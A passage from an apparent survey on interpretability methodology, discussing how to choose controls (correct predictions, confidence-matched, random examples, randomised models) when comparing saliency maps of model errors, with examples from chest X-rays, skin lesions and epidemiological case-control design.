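Plotting code often hides these differences in size by dividing each map by its largest value, or by rescaling it so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. With two classes and a plain gradient, this cancels the factor p(1 − p) completely, which helps if the investigator only wants to locate the attribution. But it also makes a map with a peak of 0.0099 look as strong as one with a peak of 0.24, so even a photograph with almost no evidence for the class will have a bright spot somewhere.

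Scaling can also magnify noise, but only if the noise stays the same size while the signal shrinks. Suppose a method that relies on random sampling has an error of about 0.002 in every score. This error is less than 1% of the range in a map with a peak of 0.24, too little to see, but 20% in a map with a peak of 0.0099, enough to create spots that look like features. An irregularity in the gradient of the logit difference shrinks by the same factor as everything else, so scaling only restores the original proportions.

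*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) offers some evidence of this on tabular data. The study ran SHAP five times on each example, each time with a different random background set. On a dataset of borrowers, the raw scores hardly changed between runs, and almost no pair of runs differed by more than a randomised baseline. But a ranking discards the size of the scores, much as scaling does, and for one type of network the three top-ranked features differed by more than the baseline in 49% of comparisons.

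The study then compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with uncertain ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Rankings were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but for the borrowers, several types of model had less stable rankings for the confident ones. The study suggests that confident predictions can have small scores that lie close together, so a modest fluctuation reorders them. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

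### Confidence and accuracy on chest X-rays

These formulas describe the size and mixture of the scores. Whether confident predictions also have more accurate maps has to be measured. The main evidence is the correlation between confidence and map accuracy in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. Radiologists outlined ten pathologies, such as fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays, and the team compared these outlines with maps from seven attribution methods. All seven methods located the pathologies less well than a separate group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, so the team used it to study confidence.

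They scaled each map from 0 to 1, applied a cut-off to turn it into a region, and divided the area shared by the region and the outline by the total area the two covered. This overlap is 0 if the two do not meet and 1 if they coincide. It rose with the model's confidence for every pathology. Across all ten pathologies together (n = 2,365), the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.285. That is a fairly weak relation, since the confidence ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the overlap ranking.

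"Confidence" here means the model's predicted probability that the pathology is present. An X-ray with a predicted probability of 0.05 counts as a low-confidence example, although the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the pathology being absent.

The scoring also creates part of the correlation. The team blanked the region whenever the probability fell below a second cut-off, chosen separately for each pathology. A blank region has zero overlap with any outline, however good the underlying map is. Suppose four X-rays have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and every map would overlap its outline by 0.4 without blanking. If the cut-off is 0.5, the recorded overlaps are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the Spearman correlation is 0.89, even though confidence is unrelated to the accuracy of these maps.

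False positives have the opposite effect because they also score zero, having a predicted region but no outline, but occur where the probability is high. When there is neither a region nor an outline, the overlap is undefined. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which used the benchmark's official scoring code, describes its average as covering only true positives, false positives and false negatives. The 0.285 therefore combines any real improvement in the maps with two effects of the scoring, and it is unclear how much would remain without them.

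In a second analysis, Saporta and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside the radiologists' outline, using only X-rays with an outline. This avoids the problem because every map has a brightest point, so nothing had to be blanked. By this measure, accuracy rose with confidence for four of the ten pathologies. The other six are weak evidence that no relation exists, because some pathologies were rare (only 11 X-rays showed a collapsed lung). Even a real correlation wouldn't mean that confidence makes maps better, because the team also found that larger pathologies had better overlap, and a large pathology could easily raise the model's confidence too.

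Chapagai and colleagues found a less uniform pattern in a much larger set of predictions, 303,768 for each of two models at three hospital sites. They measured a map's concentration on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image, and measured confidence as the distance between the logit and the decision threshold. When a model reported a finding, the two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.15 in either direction. When their convolutional network reported no finding, the correlation was between −0.36 and −0.50, meaning the maps concentrated more on the chest as the network came closer to reporting one. Concentration on the chest is a cruder measure than overlap with an outline, so these results don't contradict the earlier study.

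The results from Chapagai and colleagues show how confidence can distort a comparison between errors and controls. Findings that the network missed had more concentrated maps than findings it correctly classified as absent. If one of each is picked at random, the missed finding has the more concentrated map 65% to 78% of the time, depending on the site. Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as the mark of a near miss, where the evidence was strong but fell short of the threshold, rather than a sign that the network used the right part of the image but processed it badly. Distance from the threshold alone distinguished missed findings from true absences 70% to 84% of the time. At the two new sites, the maps added a little information beyond that distance, but only when the team refitted their error detector there.

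Some medical papers report a stronger relation with less evidence. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a correlation of 0.96 between confidence and the focus of Grad-CAM maps on 3,205 images of nine cell types. That figure can be compared with the 0.285 for X-rays only if it was calculated across individual images, because averaging within each cell type would remove most of the variation. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* links diffuse maps to lower probabilities from four example scans.

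### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to explain logits instead of probabilities, which removes the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two on networks with planted triggers, whose correct location was known. Maps of logits located the trigger better than maps of probabilities did, both for gradient methods and for methods that integrate gradients along a path, but the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

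Mapping a single logit also has a weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit can alter the map without changing any of the probabilities. If 5a were added to both of the toy model's logits, its predictions and confidence would stay the same, but the snow's share of the wolf-logit map for an animal on snow would fall from 50% to 22%. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image network. After the alteration, the network's Grad-CAM maps of logits no longer located a soccer ball, while its maps of probabilities did not change.

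Explaining the difference between two logits solves both problems, since the amount added to both cancels. The investigator then has to choose the second class. For an error, the true class is an easy choice, but the choice is less obvious for a correct prediction. With integrated gradients, the total attribution also depends more on confidence for the logit difference than for the probability. With two classes, the logit difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 at a confidence of 0.6 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the two classes are equally probable at the reference input, the total grows elevenfold between these confidences for the logit difference and fivefold for the probability.

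Plotting unscaled maps on a common colour scale shows how their scores differ in size. But on a scale that suits a peak of 0.24, a map with a peak of 0.0099 will look blank, and the viewer can't tell whether the model doesn't use the features or is already so confident that small changes to them no longer matter. Printing the largest score beside each scaled map preserves both the pattern and the size, but doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

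Investigators can address this problem by matching controls on confidence, for example by comparing an error at 0.88 confidence with a correct prediction at about 0.88. With two classes, both probability maps then have the same factor, and integrated gradients maps with a shared reference have the same total if they explain the same class. Matching does not help with loss maps, where the factors would still be 0.88 and 0.12. With many classes, it also leaves the rival classes unmatched, which was enough to remove snow from the map in the arctic fox example.

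Matching can also hide the feature under investigation. In the toy model, the probability of "wolf" depends on snow alone, so every photograph the model classifies as a wolf with 0.88 confidence has full snow. Matched controls will show exactly as much attribution to snow as the errors, and the investigator may conclude that snow is unrelated to the errors. A second, unmatched group of correct predictions would include huskies without snow, which the model classifies correctly because the snow is missing.

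## Correctly classified examples as controls

When a model labels a husky as a wolf, an investigator can compare that photograph with correctly classified huskies, which share its true class, or with correctly classified wolves, which share its predicted class. These comparisons rule out different explanations, and in the toy model only the comparison with huskies reveals the role of snow.

### Correct huskies and correct wolves

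In the toy model, a wolf on snow is classified correctly but has the same map as a misclassified husky on snow, so a high score for snow is not specific to errors. Among huskies, however, the snow score does separate errors from correct classifications. In a map of the logit difference, 3s − 1, gradient times input gives snow a score of 3 for a husky on snow, which the model gets wrong, and 0 for a husky on grass, which it gets right.

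All the maps in a comparison should explain the same quantity. A program that always maps the predicted class will explain the wolf logit for a husky misclassified as a wolf and the husky logit for a correctly classified husky. That alone can make the maps differ. For example, in a single image of a husky with snow over a fifth of the background, snow scores 0.4 in the map of the wolf logit and −0.2 in the map of the husky logit.

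Investigators can also use an error's nearest neighbours, the correctly classified examples most similar to it by some measure, such as the distance between the network's internal features. They can match any of these controls to the error on confidence.

| Control | What it shares with the error | Explanation it can exclude if the maps differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct huskies | The animal | Snow scores highly in any photograph of a husky |
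| Correct wolves | The prediction | Snow scores highly whenever the model predicts "wolf" |
| Correct nearest neighbours | Pose, lighting or scenery, if the measure captures them | The pictures differ in composition |
| Any of these, matched on confidence | Confidence as well | The model is more confident about one of them |

Matching on confidence hides the role of snow if the controls are correctly classified wolves, but not if they are correctly classified huskies. The toy model labels a husky with snow over 60% of the background "wolf" with a confidence of 0.69, while a husky it classifies correctly with the same confidence has snow over only 7%. The snow's score is 1.8 in the error and 0.2 in the control. But the model never classifies a husky correctly with a confidence above 0.73, so an error at 0.88 has no matching husky.

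*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) used both kinds of control, a correctly classified 4 and a correctly classified 9, to examine a handwritten 4 that a small network misclassified as a 9. The maps of the controls highlighted the strokes that define each digit, while the map of the misclassified 4 highlighted something else. The paper calls this a "smoking gun" for the cause of the error. However, one image of each kind is not enough to tell whether such a shift is common among errors or rare among correct 4s. If each map explained the predicted class, the maps of the two 4s would also differ simply because they explained different classes.

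*Cluster Paths* (2025) picked four portraits at random, two that a network had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified. The maps mostly highlighted hair in the correctly classified pair and facial features in the misclassified pair. If half of all maps highlighted hair regardless of whether the network was right, four random portraits would produce this split one time in 16. Four attribution methods agreed, but they were all applied to the same network and the same four portraits, so they aren't four separate confirmations.

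### Rules from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem in case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. For attribution maps, the error corresponds to the disease and the highlighted feature to the exposure. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin et al., 1992) sets out three principles for making the groups comparable, all of which also apply to attribution maps.

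Cases and controls should come from the same source population, which Wacholder and colleagues call the study base. A person belongs to it only if the study would have enrolled them as a case had they developed the disease. The natural controls for huskies labelled as wolves are therefore correctly labelled huskies, since any of them would have become a case if the model had labelled it a wolf. Wolves are outside this study base because they can't become mislabelled huskies. Wacholder and colleagues do allow controls from outside the base if the exposure is equally common there, but wolves don't meet that condition for snow when they stand on it more often than huskies do. Correctly labelled wolves are still useful for learning how the model arrives at "wolf", which is a different question from why it mislabels some huskies.

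How the cases were found also matters. In a study of male infertility, the cases are men who sought medical help, so the controls should be men who would have sought help if they were infertile. Otherwise anything related to seeking help may look like a risk factor. User-reported errors raise the same problem, because users notice some kinds of error more than others. Exclusion rules should also apply equally to both groups. An investigator who discards blurred images from the errors should discard them from the controls too, and one who checks the labels of the errors should also check the labels of the controls.

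Another principle concerns confounding. A confounder is a factor linked to both the exposure and the disease, and it can make them look related when neither affects the other. Investigators can restrict the comparison to examples that are alike in that factor, match cases and controls on it, or adjust for it in the analysis.

Finally, the exposure should be measured as accurately in one group as in the other. This is hard to guarantee with attribution maps, because their accuracy may vary with the model's confidence. People who judge whether a map highlights the snow should not know which photographs the model misclassified, because they may look harder for snow in those.

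Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options*, advise that using more than four controls per case usually adds little precision. If scores vary equally in both groups, the variance of the difference between the group averages is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the number of controls per case. This is 2 with one control, 1.25 with four and 1.1 with ten. The limit matters less when a program can score every correct prediction than when people have to inspect each map.

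### Overmatching

Wacholder and colleagues use the term overmatching for matching that biases the result or makes it less precise. One of their examples is the effect of oestrogen on cancer of the lining of the womb. Oestrogen can cause the lining to overgrow, which can lead to cancer. If researchers match women with and without cancer on whether they have this overgrowth, they remove much of the effect they wanted to measure.

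Confidence can play the same role as the overgrowth. In the toy model, snow raises the probability of "wolf", and that probability produces the error. Choosing nearest neighbours as controls carries a similar risk if the investigator measures similarity in the network's last layer, because the features there determine the logits. The closer the neighbour, the less any feature that affects the prediction can differ.

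Matching on something merely correlated with the exposure causes a milder problem. Yellow fingers are a sign of smoking but don't cause lung cancer. Matching on them would not bias the estimated effect of smoking, but it would leave fewer pairs in which only one person smokes. Matching photographs by season could likewise leave fewer pairs in which only one photograph has snow. Suppose half the photographs are from winter and half from summer, and snow appears in 90% of the winter ones and 10% of the summer ones. Then only one photograph has snow in 50% of random pairs, compared with 18% of same-season pairs.

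Wacholder and colleagues warn that overmatching in a study's design can't be corrected in the analysis. Neural network researchers can usually avoid this problem by computing saliency maps for all the correct predictions first, so that they can compare the errors with both matched and unmatched controls.

### When errors and successes have the same map

Suppose a model detects pneumonia on X-rays, some of which carry a hospital tag, and the saliency maps highlight the tag in 45 of 50 false positives and 45 of 50 true positives. A model that reports pneumonia whenever it finds a tag would produce this same result, because tagged patients with pneumonia would become true positives and tagged patients without it would become false positives. The comparison therefore rules out only the idea that a highlighted tag distinguishes false positives from true positives, and the tag may still be causing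 the false positives.

Only patients without pneumonia can produce false positives, so they are the study base, and the controls should be true negatives. If the maps highlight the tag in 5 of 50 true negatives, the difference from the false positives is 80 percentage points. One would expect this if the model relies on the tag, because it would then misclassify most tagged patients without pneumonia. This isn't proof, since the tagged patients might share something else that looks like pneumonia. Removing the tag from the same X-rays would be a more direct test.

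Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) deliberately created a shortcut of this kind in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The researchers added a coloured circle to the training images at the top right corner of the box around every stop sign and the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant. On unmarked test images, the detector's precision was about 13% lower in relative terms for stop signs and 11% lower for hydrants, while precision for other categories did not fall. The team mapped the detector's detections with D-RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records which parts, when left visible, preserve the detection.

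In one test image with a yellow marker, the detector found a real stop sign and also labelled a blue sign beneath it as a stop sign. The map of the false positive highlighted the marker, but the map of the correct detection did not. Both detections came from the same photograph, so the camera and lighting can't explain the difference. The correct detection did not represent the stop sign class well, because the average map for that class had a bright spot at the top right corner, where the markers had been during training. The two maps alone therefore don't establish that the detector uses the marker only when it errs.

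Individual maps could also be interpreted in more than one way. The detector labelled one hydrant as a bottle when its marker was out of place. The paper's text attributes this error to the hydrant's bottle-like top, but a figure caption attributes it to the marker.

A pattern that appears in both errors and successes can still be informative. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compared image models tuned on class labels with models tuned on captions. The caption-tuned models had more concentrated maps for both correct and incorrect predictions. The paper attributes this to the training rather than to a difference in accuracy. This is reasonable, but the evidence from correct and incorrect predictions consists of example images.

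*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) examined 88 errors by a classifier that identifies tree species from their bark. In each image, the maps for the true and predicted species fell on the same patch of bark. On average, the model gave the wrong species a probability of 0.55 and the true one 0.20. The paper concludes that the model used the right part of the image but failed to tell the species apart. Maps for correct predictions also fell on bark, so the location of the attribution does little to explain the errors. However, a coarse map could hide the use of different details within the same patch.

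### Comparing errors within the true class

A shortcut feature can improve predictions for some classes and worsen them for others. In the X-ray example, the tag produces correct answers for patients with pneumonia and errors for patients without it. If an investigator pools errors and correct predictions across classes, these effects may cancel out.

In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) found a reversal like this in 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, many of which had ink on the skin marking a biopsy site. The share with ink ranged from 48% for ordinary moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. A separate network located the ink, and the team averaged the saliency over the inked pixels in each photograph. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on photographs with ink saliency below a cut-off, and repeated this at increasingly high cut-offs.

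As higher cut-offs admitted photographs with more ink saliency, accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and fell for the other diagnoses. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree, was 0.806 for the rise and −0.889 for the fall. If there are no ties, −0.889 means that the higher cut-off had the lower accuracy in about 94% of all pairs of cut-offs, but tau does not measure how far accuracy fell. Because each set of photographs contained the previous one, the reported p-values, both below 0.0001, may overstate the evidence.

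Pfau and colleagues conclude that the model treated ink as a sign of those two diagnoses. In preliminary results for all diagnoses combined, two of the curves showed no downward trend, so anyone who looked only at those could have missed the effect.

The reason the model treated ink this way is less clear, because ink was rarer in photographs of melanoma (58%) than in those of most other diagnoses. When the team trained a model on data in which 66% of every group had ink, the variance in ink saliency between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). They suggest that ink may look like skin pigment, but say this needs confirmation.

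### When a difference reflects difficulty

Errors tend to come from harder examples, which may have different maps from easier ones whether or not the model gets them right. Suppose that portable X-rays, taken at the bedside, are harder to interpret and more often carry a tag, and that they account for 40 of 50 errors but only 10 of 50 correct predictions. Suppose also that the maps highlight a tag in 90% of portable X-rays and 20% of standard ones, whether or not the prediction is correct.

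The maps highlight the tag in 38 of the 50 errors (76%) and 17 of the 50 correct predictions (34%). But the rate is 90% for portable X-rays and 20% for standard ones, whether or not the prediction is correct. The 42-point difference arises entirely because portable X-rays make up a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions.

Recent studies of language models have this problem too. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined how LLaMA-3 8B answers questions using retrieved documents. For each dataset, the study built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. An attribution graph shows how strongly tokens and internal features influence one another. Correct answers had deeper graphs and used the evidence more evenly.

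The questions the model answered incorrectly may be harder than those it answered correctly, even though the two groups are the same size. The model chose the most likely token at every step, which gives one answer per question, so no question appears in both groups. The shallower graphs might therefore be due to harder questions rather than wrong answers. Sampling several answers to each question and comparing the correct ones with the incorrect ones would be a stricter test.

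*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. Such a classifier could be useful even if it mainly recognised difficult steps, but its accuracy would then be little evidence of what caused the errors.

Length is another possible confounder. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the relative position of a step accounted for 54.9% of feature importance in correct reasoning and 22.8% in incorrect reasoning. Incorrect reasoning is typically longer, which could account for part of this difference. Comparing correct and incorrect reasoning of similar length would help, but it would be overmatching if the mistake itself made the reasoning longer.

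### Contrasts built into the score

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, scored a network's parameters instead of its inputs. For each filter, a small pattern detector inside an image network, they averaged the absolute gradient of the loss over its parameters. They then standardized each filter's score using its mean and standard deviation across the validation set. On ImageNet, misclassified images had higher scores on average than correctly classified ones. Levin and colleagues see this as support for the idea that high-scoring filters are malfunctioning.

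However, the gradient of the loss is larger for errors than for correct predictions, and standardising does not remove this difference. Suppose a filter in a two-class model affects the logit difference equally in four images. The model is 90% confident in each prediction, and three of the four are correct. The filter's scores are 0.1 for each correct prediction and 0.9 for the error. After standardising, they are −0.58 and 1.73.

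The errors also had their highest scores in deeper layers, while the correct predictions often had theirs in early layers. This may be a real difference, since a factor that multiplies every filter's score equally does not obviously explain it. One could check this by comparing errors and correct predictions that give the true class the same probability and so have the same loss. With many classes, a prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.3 can be either correct or wrong.

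The paper's better evidence comes from switching filters off. Removing the 100 highest-scoring filters for each misclassified image lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing about 30 of the highest-scoring filters corrected 12% of the errors.

Levin and colleagues also used other images of the true class to investigate one error. The network had labelled a great white shark as a killer whale with a probability of 78%, and the method highlighted a seal and a boat nearby. When the team masked both, the network classified the image correctly. They then pasted the highlighted region onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but the average increase was only 3.75%, which suggests that the region does not cause the error by itself.

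Their filter scores are less suitable for finding correctly classified controls, because the nearest neighbours of an error were mostly other errors between the same two classes, such as beagles and basset hounds mistaken for each other.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, give an example in which the direction of the contrast depended on the attribution method. They trained a network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. It correctly classified about 88% of 172 test scans, from 30 patients and 30 healthy people. They then averaged the attribution maps separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

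With LRP, every map explained the score for Alzheimer's, even when the network classified the person as healthy. Maps of false positives showed less relevance than those of true positives, but in generally similar areas. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network found structures associated with the disease in these healthy people, but less convincing ones than in patients. The similar location is more informative than the lower relevance, because LRP distributes the output score among the inputs, and false positives would therefore have less relevance anyway if their scores were lower.

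With guided backpropagation, the misclassified scans had the highest values, especially the false positives. The team attributes this to the network having low confidence on these scans, so that small changes could alter its classification. The factor p(1 − p) would have this effect if the maps explained probabilities. The comparison includes only about 21 errors, divided between false positives and false negatives.

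The team also used healthy people as controls for each brain region. Healthy brains received some relevance for Alzheimer's too, so the team divided each region's relevance by its average among healthy people and called the result "gain". A region with a relevance of 12 in a patient and an average of 4 in healthy people has a gain of 3. The regions with the highest gain included the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's is known to damage. Gain becomes unstable when the healthy average is close to zero, and the ranking of regions by gain changed considerably when the team used settings that made the maps sparser.

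### Whether controls help people judge predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the predicted label, the network's confidence, and three random training images that the network had correctly assigned to the predicted class with at least 0.9 confidence. Some people saw only this, while others also saw either a heat map or the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class. Some of the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the network.

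| Additional help | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was hardly more useful than a heat map that contained no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's maps often highlighted the main object whether the prediction was right or wrong. Nearest neighbours helped more on ImageNet, where they could show, for example, that real lorikeets look different from the bird in the photograph. On the altered dog photographs, they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which made the wrong label look plausible. On unaltered dog photographs, nearest neighbours gave the best results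 when the results were weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs in the dataset.

The study also compared correct and incorrect predictions with similar confidence, between 0.4 and 0.6. Nearest neighbours were not the most effective aid on these ImageNet photographs, though they were on the easier and harder ones. About 63% of the photographs in this set that people misjudged when shown neighbours had debatable labels.

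Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time. Nobody in either experiment saw attribution maps of the control images, so the study does not test whether people judge better when they can compare the map of a possible error with maps of correct predictions.

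## Random examples, random maps and randomised models as controls

A "random control" can be a random sample of examples, a map of random scores, or a model that has learned nothing useful. Each tests a different null hypothesis (the uninteresting explanation an investigator wants to rule out), so rejecting one does not rule out the other two.

| Control | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports |
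|---|---|---|
| Maps of examples drawn at random from the dataset | The pattern is as common among the cases as in the data at large | The cases differ from ordinary examples in some way, which may have nothing to do with the error |
| Maps of random scores | The map scores no better than one that uses neither the image nor the model | The map contains some information, which may come from the image alone |
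| Maps from a model with random weights, or one trained on shuffled labels | The pattern would be the same without what the model learned | Training affects the pattern |

### One region and three comparisons

Suppose a region in the middle of the image covers 4% of the area and receives an average of 12% of the attribution in the maps of a group of examples that the model got wrong. In a map of random scores, the region would receive 4% on average, so its share is three times the chance level and the maps are clearly not uniform noise. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so maps of random examples from the same dataset might average 11% there. The maps of the errors exceed that by only one percentage point, so their emphasis on the centre is ordinary.

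Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights gives a third figure. If its maps of the same photographs also average about 11% in the region, the images or the network's architecture are enough to produce the emphasis on the centre. If they average 4%, training produced the emphasis in both errors and ordinary examples.

The chance level of 4% also depends on how the cell is chosen. Suppose a map is a grid of 5 by 5 cells, each covering 4% of the image, and the scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution. A cell chosen in advance receives 12% or more of the total score about one time in 20, but the highest-scoring cell receives 15% on average. Someone who picks the highest-scoring cell after seeing the map and compares its share with 4% will therefore nearly always get a result that looks remarkable, even though the map is pure noise.

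Fine-grained maps have the opposite problem. If each of 224 by 224 pixels had an independent random score of this kind, a region covering 4% of them would almost always receive between 3.7% and 4.3% of the total score. Neighbouring pixels in real maps tend to have similar scores, so nearly every such map will differ from this null, whatever it shows. A stricter test leaves the map unchanged and moves the region's outline to random positions.

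### How random examples differ from errors

Random examples show what maps usually look like on a dataset, and they can be chosen without deciding which properties to match. Because nothing is matched, they may differ from the errors in class, difficulty and confidence, any of which can make the maps differ.

Class alone could account for the remaining percentage point in the example. Suppose the region averages 12.5% in photographs of huskies and 10.5% in photographs of other animals, whether or not the model is right. If huskies make up three quarters of the errors and one quarter of the random sample, the region averages 12% in the errors and 11% in the random sample.

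Difficulty and confidence matter for the same reasons as with correctly classified controls. If a model is 95% accurate, a random sample of 100 examples contains about 95 correct predictions, most of them probably easier than the errors and made with more confidence. The investigator can restrict the sample to one class or confidence range, but can then estimate how common the pattern is only in that group, not in the data as a whole.

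A random sample includes some errors, so errors differ less from it than from correct predictions. Suppose a region's share averages 30% in errors and 20% in correct predictions. With an error rate of 5%, the random sample averages 20.5%, and the difference is 9.5 points. With an error rate of 40%, the random sample averages 24%, and the difference is only 6 points. Two models with the same maps for errors and for correct predictions can therefore give different results against a random control because one errs more often.

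Random examples are most useful for checking the judgement of people who look for patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues used sets of random sentences for this purpose. An investigator can do the same by mixing maps of the model's errors with maps of random examples and asking a colleague which ones highlight something suspicious.

### Random masks and edge detectors

The chance level for region share can be calculated from the region's area. For many other scores, it has to be measured by scoring random maps, and it can be surprisingly high.

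Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, evaluated attribution methods on a network that classified chest X-rays as normal, lung opacity or COVID-19. One of their scores was the area under the softmax information curve. To draw this curve, they started with a completely blurred X-ray, gradually restored the pixels that an attribution map ranked as most important, and measured the image's information content and the network's softmax probability at each step. A large area means the network recovers its prediction when the image still contains little information.

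They also included a random mask, which restores pixels without regard to importance.

| Method | What it does | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Integrated gradients, altered to reduce noise | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients along a path from a reference input | 0.711 |
| Random mask | Ranks pixels at random | 0.683 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | Averages maps of noisy copies | 0.639 |
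| XRAI | Ranks regions instead of pixels | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last layer's channels by their gradients | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | A variant of Grad-CAM | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | Weights channels by the model's confidence instead of gradients | 0.491 |

Only two of the seven methods beat the random mask. Grad-CAM's 0.594 is well below the measured chance level, though it might look respectable to someone who assumes that chance is 0.5. On brain scans, the random mask scored highest at 0.705, ahead of ScoreCAM at 0.579.

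Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, and they do not conclude that random masks explain the network better. They describe the metric as unstable and advise caution in using it. The scores also did not match their visual assessment, in which Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM gave some of the clearest maps. When they measured accuracy instead of softmax probability, ScoreCAM did best on the brain scans, though with an area of only 0.084.

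Luck is not a very convincing explanation for the brain scan results, because the curve combines over 1,300 samples and luck should mostly average out. The metric may matter more, because random pixels are spread over the whole image and may restore a rough outline of everything, whereas a concentrated map restores one part first. The team measured information by the entropy of the image's histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness. Rearranging the pixels would not change the entropy, so it does not measure whether they form a recognisable picture. The team did not test this explanation.

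An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, is often harder to beat than random scores. It uses only the image, so it shows how well a map can do without information about the network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. They trained networks to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain patch. One patch, a smiley emoji, made the network classify the image as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. They measured the correlation between each method's map and the area of the patch, which was 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224.

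Most of the 16 methods produced maps that were little or no better at locating the patch than the edge detector, which never used the network, even though Casper and colleagues gave the methods images that contained the patch. The edge detector had some advantage, since a pasted emoji is likely to have strong edges inside it. The result doesn't mean that the methods' maps didn't depend on the network.

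### Randomising the model

A map can do better than random scores and still contain no information about what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this.

The *model parameter randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and another randomises one layer at a time. A method whose maps stay the same does not depend on the weights, so it can't help debug them.

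The *data randomisation test* shuffles the training labels and trains a second network on them. This network can only memorise which label goes with which image. In the experiments, it reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. If an attribution method produces similar maps for this network and the properly trained one, it does not explain the relationship between images and labels. In the paper's example of CT scans, an explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

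The team tested an Inception network on ImageNet and smaller networks on images of digits and clothing. Maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed when they randomised the weights. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. They did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted parts of the digit that a viewer could find plausible.

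In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the trained weights are 1, −2, 1 and 2. Gradient times input gives 0, −2, 3 and 10. With random weights of −1, 1, 2 and −1.5, it gives 0, 1, 6 and −7.5. The absolute scores rank the pixels in the same order both times, so their Spearman correlation is 1, while the correlation for the signed scores is −0.4. Bright pixels tend to get large absolute scores whatever the weights are, so a plot of those scores shows the input image even when the network has learned nothing.

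Some maps may also reflect the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that several methods produce maps resembling edge detection for a single convolutional layer with random weights. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same across a uniform area but changes at an edge. They allow that such a map could still be informative about the architecture, though not about what the network has learned.

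Viewers can't reliably notice the problem by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that, for some methods, the similarity measures distinguished the randomised network from the original even though the maps looked much the same.

### The dispute over the tests

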